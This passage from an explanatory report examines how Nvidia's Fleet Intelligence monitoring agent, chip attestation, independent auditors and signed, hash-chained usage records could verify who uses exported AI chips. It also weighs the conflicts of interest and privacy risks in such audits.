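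A cloud company that refuses the requirement to join Fleet Intelligence may find it harder to expand, because official partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would also have to join. In a statement of 30 November, relayed by Trading Center, Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, described plans to make it mandatory for non-American neoclouds and confirmed that it checks customers' sites after shipment. The coverage figure does not show how many checks found a problem.

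### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves, and stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking or "kill switches". A small program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a website where the operator can see all its machines. The agent can read data but can't change how a machine works.

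According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent's GPU measurements include power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors. The agent also measures the server's CPUs, storage and network use, and monitors its drivers, containers and fast network connections. It can save the readings to local files, which an auditor could examine without access to NVIDIA's website. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains how an operator can download an inventory for a chosen period and "compute zone", a group of machines in one location.

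The service also checks the chips by attestation, daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. An auditor could therefore use the check on the B200s in Norway but not on the chips in the Brisbane cluster.

Utilisation over time is the most useful reading for the reconciliation because it shows when each chip was idle. The inventory can also reveal that a server has disappeared from a site. But the readings do not identify the company renting the machines. If the intermediary's list shows a Singapore firm on 64 chips, the agent may confirm that those chips were busy, but it cannot confirm that the firm was using them.

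The readings also depend on whoever installed the agent. An operator could leave it off some servers, so the auditor has to compare the inventory with purchase records. The chip's signature covers its firmware and settings but not its usage history, which an operator with full control of a server might be able to alter. On a bare metal server, the tenant would have to install the agent.

Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware. Even correct location data would have shown nothing wrong in the Norwegian case, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

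### Who should see the records

Providers and chip suppliers can afford to audit their customers and know the equipment well, but they also profit from those customers. In October 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. He later testified that Megaspeed had denied inspectors access to some boxes. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the inspectors got access on another occasion or Nvidia counted the chips in another way.

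Under a programme introduced in July 2026, Nvidia guarantees a new data centre a minimum revenue and takes a share of the rental income above that. Its finance chief told investors that "we get paid twice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Finding a prohibited customer could therefore cost Nvidia rental income as well as future chip sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that some cloud companies objected to Nvidia deciding whom they could serve. They also have reason to be wary of showing Nvidia their customer lists, because it rents out computing capacity itself through DGX Cloud.

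An independent auditor could solve much of this problem. The auditor would see the full list, tell the provider which customers failed a check, and report only totals for the rest. The provider could then learn that 46% of the capacity went to Chinese companies without learning their names. However, if the intermediary chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to please the intermediary. The provider could instead choose the auditor and have the intermediary pay, or a government could accredit auditors, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes for reports to BIS.

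Signed usage records would make the auditor's work more reliable. Each time the system assigned a chip, it would record the chip's identifier, a customer number and the start and end times, and sign the record. If each record also contained a digital fingerprint of the one before it, deleting or changing an entry later would break the chain of fingerprints. The provider or the hardware should hold the signing key, because an intermediary with the key could sign an entirely new history. The signature would show that nobody had altered a record, but not that the customer number belonged to the real user.

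The intermediary could protect its customer list in a similar way. Each month it would send the provider a fingerprint of the list combined with random text, so that the provider couldn't test guesses at the names. In an audit a year later, the auditor could check that it had received the original list rather than one written for the audit. An intermediary could still omit a customer from the start, so the auditor would also need to sample chip-hours from the allocation log.

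An audit can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. Records of when a company's chips are busy may reveal when it is training a new model, and monitoring systems can leak. The Vanguard USA mentions a report that linked 32 restricted Nvidia chips to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool. An auditor can limit the harm by checking identity documents at the intermediary's office without copying them, and by deleting the usage records of customers who pass.
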